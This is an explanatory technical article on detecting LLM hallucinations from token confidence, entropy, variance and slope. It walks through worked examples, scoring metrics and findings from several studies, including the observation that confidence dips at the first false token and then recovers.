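# Variance and decline in a language model's confidence as early signs of hallucination

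## Hallucination, token confidence and how detectors are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of what they write is false or has no basis in the document a user supplied, yet it reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. A model computes a probability for every token before writing it, so if these probabilities start to fluctuate or fall when a false passage begins, they could serve as a warning sign that takes little extra computation. Testing this idea takes care because the probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next, not whether a statement is true, and because researchers use both "hallucination" and "detecting" to mean several different things.

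### From hidden state to chosen token

Each layer of a language model computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers, each hidden state holds 2,048 numbers. To choose the next token, the model compares the final layer's hidden state at the last position with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in Qwen. Each comparison gives a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

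Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a small example with a two-number hidden state and a four-token vocabulary. A customer-service model has read "refund order please" and can look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The hidden state is (1.0, 0.5) and the learned vector for "look up" is (2.0, 1.0), so that token's logit is 1.0 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.5. The other logits are 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax converts the four logits into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

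A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "escalate" would come up about one time in five. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation.

*Token confidence* is the probability the model gave to the token it actually produced: 0.637 if that was "look up", 0.202 if sampling happened to land on "escalate". The natural logarithm of that number is the *log-probability* (−0.45 and −1.60 here), which is the form software usually reports. *Token entropy* measures how spread out the whole distribution is. Multiply each probability by its logarithm, add up the results and flip the sign:

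H = −Σ p ln p

For the four tokens above, the entropy is 0.96. It would be 1.39, the maximum, if all four were equally likely, and 0 if the model were completely certain, so high entropy means low certainty.

Confidence and entropy measure different things, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Entropy depends on the distribution and not on the token drawn from it, as *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) points out, so it stays at 0.96 whether the model looks up the order or escalates the case. A single token's probability, according to *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026), does not account for the alternatives. Confidence can be 0.20 when one other token holds the remaining 0.80, which gives an entropy of 0.50, or when eighty others hold 0.01 each, which gives an entropy of about 4.0.

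Both numbers also change with the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before softmax. With identical logits, Hydari and Iqbal's "look up" token has a probability of 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and 0.453 at temperature 2, so a confidence figure means little without the temperature used to compute it.

Token confidence does not measure truth. Gumaan (2025) warns in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a model can give a guess high probability because the guess fits patterns in its training data. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, averaged the token log-probabilities in each answer and converted the average back into a probability. Correct answers scored about 0.90 per token and the rest about 0.86, with heavy overlap. The five most confident wrong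 answers all scored near 0.95. Refusals also scored high, because each word of a fluent "I don't know" is easy to predict.

### What counts as a hallucination

Suppose a model summarises an article that says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In Gumaan's examples, a summary that puts the tower in Rome contradicts the source, while one that includes "Paris is home to the largest rainforest in Europe" adds a claim the source never mentioned. An older convention calls the contradiction "intrinsic" and the addition "extrinsic". According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the benchmark HalluLens has since redefined "intrinsic" to cover anything the supplied material doesn't support and "extrinsic" to cover anything the training data doesn't support. Plain descriptions are safer than these terms because the rainforest claim is extrinsic under the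 older convention and intrinsic under the newer one.

A hallucination can be a *false claim about the world* or a *claim unsupported by a supplied document*. The second kind can be true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts any output inconsistent with the source, "regardless of whether it is factually correct". If a summary correctly adds that a tower opened in 1889, but the source doesn't mention the date, a strict annotator still marks the claim as hallucinated. If the source gives the wrong date and the model repeats it, the claim is false but faithful to the source. A model would probably assign high probability to a well-known date, so a detector that looks for low probability would miss it even when the date is labeled as hallucinated.

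A *wrong reasoning step* is another kind of error. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and an early mistake can spoil later steps that are fine in themselves, such as correct arithmetic on a wrong number. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat each sentence as a step with two labels: whether the step introduces something incorrect or unsupported, and whether the reasoning up to that point has gone off course. In their data from a Llama model, 39% of steps have the first label and 59% have the second. Claude 4.5 assigned both labels, and human experts checked a sample.

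The labels also differ in how much text each one covers. In RAGTruth, a widely used corpus of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, human annotators labeled individual words. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 datasets, gives each whole answer a single label, assigned by GPT-4o-mini, and excludes abstentions. Other datasets label single claims or sentences. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how such benchmarks measure hallucination, shows that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the unit of annotation and the matching score used with it.

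Human annotators also disagree about where hallucinated spans start and end. Belikova and Rykov used a dataset in which several people had marked the same answers, and compared each person's spans with the majority of the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when spans got credit for overlapping characters.

### Onset, and three jobs for a detector

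Each token of an answer gets a 1 if an annotator marked it as hallucinated and a 0 if not. A *span* is an unbroken run of 1s, and the *onset* is the token where a span starts. (In a reasoning chain, the onset is the first step of the faulty stretch.) *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses the word only for the first span in an answer, whereas *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) covers the first token of every span. Under either definition, annotators may start the same span at different words, so nobody should expect a detector to find the onset to the exact token.

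Onsets are also rare. Itkin counted transitions between labels in RAGTruth and found that 0.4% of faithful tokens are followed by a hallucinated one. Of the hallucinated tokens, 91% are followed by another, so the average hallucinated span is about 11 tokens long.

Now take an answer of 120 tokens with a false date at tokens 60 to 67.

- **Judging the finished answer** means reading all 120 tokens and returning one verdict.
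- **Locating the false span** means returning "60 to 67". The detector may still use everything, including what the model wrote afterwards.
- **Raising an alarm** means deciding at token 60, with nothing after it to go on.

A detector that first reacts at token 118 may classify the answer correctly but react too late to be useful as an alarm. Belikova and Rykov note that one can usually combine token-level scores into a verdict on the whole answer, but can't use that verdict to locate the hallucination. So a study that finds that low average confidence identifies bad answers doesn't show that confidence changes when the hallucination begins. The usual scores also don't measure detection delay, the number of tokens between the onset of a hallucination and the alarm.

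### Scoring a detector on ten answers

In a hypothetical example, a detector scores ten finished answers, four of which contain a hallucination. Each answer's suspicion score is one minus its lowest token confidence.

| Suspicion score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | false | sound | false | false | sound | sound | false | sound | sound | sound |

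Pairing every false answer with every sound one gives 24 pairs, and the false answer has the higher score in 19 of them. That fraction, 0.79, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated item above a random sound one. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

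Acting on the scores requires a cut-off for flagging answers. *Recall* is the share of false answers that the detector flags, *precision* is the share of flagged answers that are false, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that the detector flags. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum.

| Flag scores above | Flags (correct) | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | F1 |
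|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 (1) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 4 (3) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.28 | 7 (4) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The AUROC is 0.79 in every row because the ranking never changes. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. If only 12 answers in 1,200 were false, a detector with the middle row's recall and false-alarm rate would catch 9 of them but also flag 198 sound answers, so about 4% of its flags would be right. Onsets are rarer still, at 0.4% of opportunities.

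AUROC and F1 can move in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues tested a detector that reads hidden states on the early, middle and late thirds of reasoning chains. Its AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the early third to 0.82 in the late third, while its F1 rose from under 0.35 to nearly 0.78. Wrong steps were rarer early on, and with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 the detector caught about a third of them there, compared with more than 80% late in the chain.

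A detector's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per token or per answer. Itkin's answers are about 120 tokens long, so with a 1% rate per token, around 70% of answers without hallucinations would set off at least one alarm if false alarms were independent. Keeping the rate to 1% per answer would require a per-token rate near one in ten thousand.

### Probes and levels of access

Lu and colleagues used a detector called a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. To build one, researchers collect hidden states from many answers, label the answers, and fit a model (often just a weighted sum with a cut-off) that predicts the label from the hidden state. They then test it on answers that were not used to fit it. Kazei took the hidden state at the last token of each question, before Qwen had written anything, compressed it to 16 numbers and fitted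 a logistic regression.

A probe can predict well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge, because some questions are visibly harder than others. Kazei therefore also trained classifiers on features of the question alone, such as its words, length and subject. The probe beat the best of these by about three percentage points at most when predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly, which is within the noise. It beat them by 7.4 points when distinguishing upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. Many probing studies omit this control, so their accuracies deserve some suspicion.

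Probes need the inside of the model, and often nobody outside the developer has that. Researchers sort detectors into three levels of access:

- **Text only** ("black-box"): the detector sees what the model wrote. It can ask the model how sure it is, or sample several answers and check whether they agree.
- **Token probabilities** ("gray-box"): the detector also sees the numbers behind confidence and, at least in part, entropy. Every method that tracks variance or decline in confidence belongs here.
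- **Internal states** ("white-box"): the detector reads hidden states or other internal signals, as probes do.

More access means more information, though Li and colleagues found that it doesn't guarantee better detection.

The middle level is less widely available than it sounds. Commercial services commonly expose token probabilities, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), but usually not the full distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) works around this by lumping the missing probability into a single "other" token, which probably makes the computed entropy slightly too low. Reasoning models may not expose token probabilities at all. A 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation listed log-probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, and a developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*,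 quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra can't be run with reasoning switched off, so if the restriction still applies, confidence-based detectors can't be used on that model at all.

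## From token probabilities to variance and trend

A 120-token answer has 120 token confidences. To decide whether to give a warning, a detector usually reduces them to a *scalar summary*, a single number such as the mean, minimum or variance, and compares it with a cut-off. In an appendix to their study of reasoning chains, Lu and colleagues write that "high variance or a consistent downward trend" in confidence often correlates with the onset of hallucination, and a scalar summary could capture either pattern.

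Lu and colleagues offer this as a rationale but don't test it. It appears in an appendix that describes several ways of representing a reasoning step and briefly explains why each might work. They give no citation for it and don't measure confidence around the onset of a hallucination. They did train a classifier on 32 numbers computed from token confidences, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.75. But that figure measures how well all 32 numbers together identify hallucinated steps, including steps deep inside a faulty stretch. In principle, low average confidence could account for most of that performance.

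Another representation in the appendix uses only the hidden state at the least confident token of a step. The reasoning is that a single invented name or wrong connective often comes with a sharp drop in confidence, which an average that includes easy function words would hide. A sharp drop on one token is different from a steady decline over a whole sentence, and a measure of one can miss the other.

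### The 32 numbers

Lu and colleagues compute each step's vector from only that step's token confidences. The table lists the features they name, with values for a made-up eight-token step in which every token has confidence 0.9 except the fourth, which has 0.1.

| Group | Features | Values for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and spread | Mean, median, standard deviation, standard deviation divided by mean | 0.80, 0.90, 0.26, 0.33 |
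| Extremes and quantiles | Minimum, maximum, range; 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles | 0.10, 0.90, 0.80; 0.90 for all three |
| Threshold ratios | Share of tokens above 0.5, above 0.7 and below 0.3 | 0.875, 0.875, 0.125 |
| Dynamics | First confidence, last confidence, mean of the final third, largest jump or drop between neighbours | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 |
| Histogram | Share of tokens in each of ten bins | 0.125 in one low bin, 0.875 in the top bin, 0 elsewhere |

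These add up to 27 or 28 numbers, depending on whether the largest jump and the largest drop count separately. Lu and colleagues give the percentiles only as examples, so the rest may be other percentiles.

Some of the 32 numbers are redundant or nearly so. The range is the maximum minus the minimum. If the ten bins are equally wide, the threshold ratios add almost nothing to the histogram, because 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 all fall on bin edges. The share of tokens above 0.7, for example, is the top three bins added together.

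More important for the claim about decline, only the features in the "dynamics" row depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffle the sentence and the others keep exactly the same values. The list also names no fitted slope, which is the usual way to measure a trend. A classifier could build a rough substitute by comparing the mean of the final third with the overall mean, or the last confidence with the first. (Another classifier, DRIFT-logp, does use a slope along with the variance.)

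The first and last confidences are unreliable endpoints for a trend, though. Many different words can begin a sentence, so the first token may have low confidence for reasons unrelated to hallucination. The last token is usually a full stop, and its confidence mostly reflects how predictable the end of the sentence was. The mean of the final third is steadier, but it isn't available until the sentence ends.

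### Standard deviation, coefficient of variation and slope

Call the confidences c₁ to cₙ, with t for a token's position. Their mean is c̄, and t̄ is the mean position. The *standard deviation* measures how far a typical confidence lies from the mean:

s = √[ Σ (cₜ − c̄)² / n ]

The *variance* is s², so it always ranks responses in the same order as the standard deviation s. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which makes a visible difference for short steps. In the example, the standard deviation becomes 0.28 instead of 0.26.

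The *coefficient of variation* divides the deviation by the mean:

CV = s / c̄

The coefficient of variation expresses the spread of confidence relative to its mean, so it rises when mean confidence falls, even if the spread stays the same. For example, a standard deviation of 0.12 gives a coefficient of 0.15 when the mean is 0.80 and 0.30 when the mean is 0.40.

Finally, the *least-squares slope* is the steepness of the straight line that best fits the confidences, in the sense of making the squared vertical misses as small as possible:

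b = Σ (t − t̄)(cₜ − c̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

A slope of −0.05 means that confidence falls by 0.05 per token along the fitted line.

The five sequences below each have eight tokens and a mean confidence of exactly 0.80, so a detector that used only average confidence could not tell them apart.

| Confidences | Standard deviation | Slope | Minimum | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
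| 0.9, with one dip to 0.1 at position 4 | 0.26 | +0.010 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, with one dip to 0.1 at position 7 | 0.26 | −0.048 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Falling evenly from 0.975 to 0.625 | 0.11 | −0.050 | 0.625 | 0.05 |
| Rising evenly from 0.625 to 0.975 | 0.11 | +0.050 | 0.625 | 0 |

In the second row, seven tokens lie 0.1 above the mean and one lies 0.7 below it. The squared deviations add up to 7 × 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.56. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.07, whose square root is 0.26. For the slope, the mean position is 4.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 42. The low token is half a position before the middle and 0.8 below the other tokens, so the numerator is (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4, and the slope is 0.4 / 42, or about 0.01.

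If the dip moves to position 7, the numerator becomes 2.5 × (−0.8) = −2.0 and the slope becomes −0.048, almost the same as for the steady decline, even though the other seven tokens still have identical confidence. One hard-to-predict word near the end of a sentence can therefore look like a downward trend if only the slope is checked. The same word at the start would produce an upward trend of 0.067 per token.

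Lu and colleagues wrote of a "consistent" trend, which requires more than a negative slope. One way to check consistency is to calculate the share of the variance that the fitted line accounts for, which is 100% for the steady decline and 17% for the late dip. Another is to take the median of the slopes between every pair of tokens. This median is −0.05 for the steady decline and 0 for the late dip, where most pairs don't include the token that dips. Neither measure is among the features they name.

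Variance, by contrast, doesn't depend on order, so it is the same for the falling and rising sequences and for any reordering of them. Variance and trend also aren't separate signals, since all of the spread in the falling sequence comes from the decline. An alarm triggered by high variance would respond to a steep decline, a steep rise and, most strongly, a single deep dip.

The mean also limits the variance. Each confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its square can't exceed it, and the variance can't exceed c̄(1 − c̄). The standard deviation can be at most 0.40 when the mean is 0.80, and at most 0.22 when the mean is 0.95. So if hallucinated answers have higher variance, part of the reason may be that their average confidence is lower. To show that variance adds information beyond the mean, a study has to compare answers with similar average confidence.

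Variance also depends on the length of the response. One dip from 0.9 to 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 0.26 in an eight-token sentence but only 0.07 in a 120-token answer. A false date that takes up one or two tokens could therefore noticeably raise the variance of its sentence but barely change that of the whole answer. If a detector uses the same cut-off for every response, it is more likely to miss the same dip in a longer one. Detectors can avoid this by computing variance over a fixed number of recent tokens, but the estimate is noisier.

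Many detectors use log-probabilities in place of probabilities, which changes the results. Logarithms stretch the low end of the scale, so a small fall in probability, such as from 0.10 to 0.01, becomes a large fall in log-probability. In the table, the dip's standard deviation is 2.3 times that of the steady decline, but with log-probabilities the ratio rises to five. The late dip's slope nearly matched the steady decline's when measured in probabilities, but it is about twice as steep in log-probabilities (−0.131 against −0.063 per token). A detector that fits a line to log-probabilities is therefore even more likely to misclassify one surprising word as a trend.

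### Variance across resampled responses

The variance discussed so far is *confidence variance*, the spread of token confidences within one response or step. *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (Kumar, 2025) instead measures variance at each token position across several answers to the same question.

Kumar gave a model the first 300 characters of a passage and a question about it, and had it write three completions at temperature 0.9. The idea is that a model without the relevant knowledge will behave differently on each attempt. At each position, the method computes the variance of the log-probabilities of the three completions' tokens, and flags the position as hallucinated if the variance exceeds 0.5. For example, token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a variance of 0.503, just over the threshold.

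The idea is reasonable, but comparing confidences position by position is a poor way to carry it out. If one completion begins "It opened in 1889" and another "The tower opened in 1889", the method compares a date with a preposition at the fourth position. It can also miss disagreement. Suppose the three completions give 1887, 1889 and 1891, each with a confidence of 0.3. The variance is zero, although at most one of the dates can be right. Reading the answers would reveal the disagreement, but neither method would catch a false date that the model repeats three times with a confidence of 0.95.

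Kumar applied the method to three models on 100 questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, choosing questions that the passage doesn't answer. Kumar reports "hallucination rates" of 72% of tokens for GPT-Neo 125M, 65% for Falcon 1B and 27% for Mistral 7B, and concludes that larger models hallucinate less.

These rates are the share of positions where the variance exceeded 0.5, so the evaluation uses the detector's own threshold to decide what counts as a hallucination. Nobody marked which tokens were actually unsupported, and Kumar reports no precision, recall or AUROC. The missing labels matter more because none of the questions has an answer in its passage. Almost any definite answer is therefore unsupported, and Mistral's low rate could mean that it declined to answer more often or that it made things up more consistently. The experiment does show that Mistral's token probabilities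 varied less from one completion to the next.

Kumar's other findings have the same problem. Flagged tokens became more common after about position 20 in the two smaller models, which Kumar reads as uncertainty building up over a long answer. But completions also diverge as they go on, so later columns compare less closely related words, and variance would rise even if every completion were true. Kumar also reports that cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6 ranked the models in the same order. This shows that the ranking is stable, but doesn't show whether it has anything to do with hallucination. Kumar also gives a rate of about 60% for Mistral with a single completion, which is inconsistent with the formula because the variance would always be zero and no token could exceed the cut-off.

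Kumar acknowledges that the method works poorly on short or nearly deterministic answers. Completions under 15 tokens rarely showed meaningful variance. This is a serious limit, because many factual questions have answers of only a few words.

### What the numbers cost to compute

Tracking token confidence within a single response takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the probabilities. A program can keep the variance and slope up to date with three running totals: the sum of the confidences, the sum of their squares, and the sum of each confidence times its position. Each new token requires only a handful of additions and multiplications, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters performs about 3.4 billion operations to generate that token, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. Token entropy takes more work because it requires a sum over the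 whole vocabulary, but even 152,000 terms add only a tiny fraction to the total.

Resampling takes far more computation. Three completions mean generating three times as many tokens, and a detector can't judge position 30 until all three have reached it. Generating them in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. The prompt doesn't have to be billed three times, however. According to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, a developer who requests several answers at once pays for the output of each answer but only once for the input.

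Some providers have also reduced the control over sampling that such methods rely on. Google deprecated the temperature setting in its Gemini interface in July 2026. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes how to call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, says that recent Claude models return an error for any temperature below 1 and give exactly one answer per request. A developer can still send these models the same question three times and compare the answers, but can't use Kumar's temperature of 0.9.

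### Which services return token probabilities

Calculating variance and trend is simple, but in late 2026 most users of the leading commercial models lack access to the token probabilities it requires.

OpenAI still restricts access to token probabilities when its models reason. Its guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so neither returns token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, so developers can track confidence in these models' answers, but only when the models answer without reasoning first. Developers therefore can't follow confidence from one reasoning step to the next, and they may have to give up some accuracy for a chance to detect errors.

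Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns an empty log-probability field. Anthropic directs developers to its own interface for some other missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for log-probabilities, so they are probably unavailable there too.

Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them as an official feature of Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. Google's reference documentation, which now covers Gemini 4, still describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each chosen token and another that adds up to 20 alternatives, but it doesn't specify which models support them. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither of the newer models returned log-probabilities,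 though Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that this was intentional and that the 3.x models no longer return them.

Since September 18, 2026, Google has also limited the older Gemini 2.5 family to existing users. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1. If the forum reply also applies to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a confidence-based detector built on 2.5 Pro would have stopped receiving token probabilities. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns them. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* used to have a section on log-probabilities, but a newer Japanese version of the guide, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, does not, which hints that Gemini 4 may not return them.

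People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the hidden states and every logit at every token, including tokens in the reasoning. Lu et al. and Kumar used such models.

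## What confidence does when a false passage begins

Researchers can't tell one deep dip in confidence from a steady decline by slope alone, but they can by lining up many hallucinated spans at their first token and comparing the token probabilities at each position. The results favor the dip. Uncertainty jumps at the first false token and soon falls back, while the model continues the false passage.

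### The first false token and the ones after it

Snel and Oh used RAGTruth answers from four open models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B Instruct. They ran the models on these answers again to recover the logits, which gave them probabilities for 6,857 hallucinated spans. They grouped the hallucinated tokens by position within the span and calculated an AUROC for each group against the tokens annotators had left unmarked.

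Entropy separated the first tokens of false spans from sound tokens with an AUROC near 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens in those spans, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5 for every signal. The 10th percentile of token confidence was also lower among first tokens than among later ones, so the very low confidences were concentrated at the start of the span. Because the median span is six to eight tokens long, most of a typical false passage looks about as confident as sound text.

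These figures pool tokens from many answers. Snel and Oh also calculated the AUROC within each answer, which is closer to how a detector would run on a single answer as it is generated. The average pattern was the same, but the results for first tokens varied widely between answers. Some of that spread is unavoidable, because an answer with one hallucinated span has only one first token, and its AUROC is just the share of sound tokens with lower entropy. The spread still matters for a warning system, because if the first hallucinated token's entropy ranks in the middle of its answer, any entropy cut-off that flags it will also flag half of the sound tokens.

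### Entropy just before and after the onset

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) aligned 1,136 RAGTruth spans, each at least three tokens long, at their onset. Mean entropy rose from 1.18 before the onset to 1.66 at the onset.

However, that entropy comes from TinyLlama-1.1B, a separate small model that read each answer and supplied its own next-token probabilities. Itkin used a separate model so that the detector would work without access to the model that wrote the answer, since two of the six writing models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The jump shows that false passages tend to begin where TinyLlama predicts the text poorly. The same jump could occur even if the writing model gave a false name a probability of 95%.

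Itkin also compared hallucinated and non-hallucinated text written in response to the same question. When the two texts came from different writers, TinyLlama's entropy was 0.295 higher for the hallucinated one. When they came from the same writer, the gap was only 0.090, based on 7,492 tokens from 69 questions. Holding the writer constant thus removed about 70% of the gap, and Itkin concludes that entropy partly reflects each model's style. Style is less likely to distort the jump at the onset, which is measured between neighboring positions in the same answer.

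TinyLlama's entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.551 as a detector of all hallucinated tokens. Itkin attributes this to the use of an outside model, but the entropy of the model that wrote the text might not do much better. The AUROC over whole spans can be low even when the signal at the first token is clear. If every position is compared with the same non-hallucinated tokens, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the individual positions, weighted by their number of tokens. For example, if the AUROC in ten-token spans is 0.8 for the first token and 0.52 for each of the other nine, the average is about 0.55.

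Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, measured entropy in the model that wrote the answers. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoned step by step about images, and they counted content that conflicted with the image as hallucinated. In 763 hallucinated answers, entropy rose by 0.245 on average from the token before the hallucination to its first token. At randomly chosen tokens in 465 correct answers, the average change was 0.012. In the hallucinated answers, entropy dropped sharply at the second token of the hallucination, although hallucinated passages in a smaller sample typically ran for 50 to 70 tokens.

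The two groups differed much less before the false passage began than at its start. This is evidence against a gradual decline in confidence that could serve as a warning before the first false word.

### Why confidence recovers

Suppose a model doesn't know who designed a certain bridge and writes "Gustave" with a confidence of 0.3. The next token will almost certainly be "Eiffel", even if Eiffel had nothing to do with the bridge. The false name then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts later tokens, so a clause about his tower in Paris is easy to predict too.

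Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, derive this recovery from Bayes' rule. They make the simplifying assumption that a model first holds a probability for each possible answer and then writes a token that fits one of them. Let *b* be the probability of "Eiffel" before the name begins, *g* the chance of writing "Gustave" if the answer is Eiffel, and *r* an upper limit on the chance that any of the other answers would lead to "Gustave". Once the model has written "Gustave", the probability of Eiffel is at least

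g b / (g b + r)

With *b* = 0.3, *g* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.01, this is 0.27 / 0.28, or about 0.96. One token has raised the probability from 0.3 to at least 0.96, and the formula does not depend on whether Eiffel is the right answer.

They measured how certain models were of the second token in wrong answers whose first token fitted the correct answer. When the second token also fitted, as in "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington", the average entropy at that token was just 0.05 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.10 for Llama-3.1-70B. When the second token was wrong, as in "Adam Lambert" for "Adam Smith", the averages were 0.43 and 0.59.

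Uncertainty is greatest where the possible answers diverge, which isn't always where an annotator starts the span. Someone who marks all of "Adam Lambert" as false puts the onset at "Adam", but confidence may not dip until "Lambert". Averaging spans aligned by their labeled starts blurs these dips, so the average dip probably looks shallower than many individual ones.

Larger chat models may also have shallower dips. Yeom and colleagues examined wrong answers in which the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 but began with a different one. Among models trained to follow instructions, average confidence in the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 in one with 72 billion. In Llama models it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. Base models, which haven't had that training, stayed near 0.3 at every size. Today's leading models are more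 capable than any of these, so the dip at the start of a hallucination could be smaller in them than in Llama 2.

### Harmless choices cause dips too

Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model picks. If the model gives similar probabilities to a true name and a false one, the entropy is the same whichever it writes. High entropy can therefore show where an error is likely, but not whether the model made one. Token confidence does depend on which token the model picks, but it is also low when the model samples an unlikely word that happens to be right.

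Yeom and colleagues call the point where a model gives its answer the *commitment step*. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500 questions in full sentences and aligned the sentences at that step. Entropy peaked there in both correct and false sentences. It was higher on average in the false ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily, and the difference at the commitment step was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). The peak also doesn't reliably locate the answer, since the token with the highest entropy was the commitment step in only 20% of sentences and was within one token of it in 32%.

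Token confidence changed little, averaging between 0.85 and 0.95 for most of the sentence and falling to about 0.78 at its lowest. Its AUROC for separating false sentences from correct ones was between 0.55 and 0.62 at every position, with no peak at the commitment step.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may help explain why this result seems to conflict with Snel and Oh's 0.8. Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of false passages with all sound tokens, including words such as "of" and the predictable second halves of names. Yeom and colleagues compared answers only with other answers. Some of the 0.8 therefore probably comes from recognizing that a name, date or other specific detail is about to begin, whether or not that detail is correct. Snel and Oh did run a control that grouped sound tokens by their position in the answer, but the third token of an answer is a poor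 match for the start of a name in mid-sentence. The first tokens of true names and dates would be a better control.

Choice points can't fully explain why confidence was a weaker signal in full sentences. When the same Qwen model gave answers of a few words, its confidence in the first token separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. One possible reason for the difference is that Yeom and colleagues kept only full sentences with a single unambiguous answer, which may have removed many of the vaguer replies.

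Entropy can be high even when the model is not uncertain about the facts. In one of their examples, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" 0.131, all of which can begin an accepted name for the building. The most probable token is "Mos", at 0.312, which begins a wrong answer. If the three correct beginnings shared all the probability in the same proportions, the entropy would still be about 1.04, although every option would lead to the right cathedral.

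Accurate names often cause false alarms. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, divided 157 biographies by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, about 15% of them hallucinated, and had other models score the text. With Llama 3 8B, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.57. At the cut-off with the best F1, it flagged 86% of the hallucinated units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were hallucinated, barely better than flagging at random. Uncertainty scores were often high for accurate names. As with TinyLlama, the probabilities came from models that did not write the text, so the result may understate how well ChatGPT's own probabilities would detect hallucinations.

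Deng and colleagues found that the generating model's own entropy often jumps in correct answers too. The jump exceeded their threshold at 8.5% of tokens in correct answers, compared with 10.1% in hallucinated answers. The largest jump in a correct answer averaged 1.76, about seven times the average jump at the onset of a hallucination. A detector that flagged only unusually large jumps would therefore flag many correct answers and miss many onsets.

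### Confidence normally rises as text goes on

A fall in confidence means little unless we know how confidence changes in ordinary text. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this with the *branching factor*, which is *e* raised to the power of the average entropy. A branching factor of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

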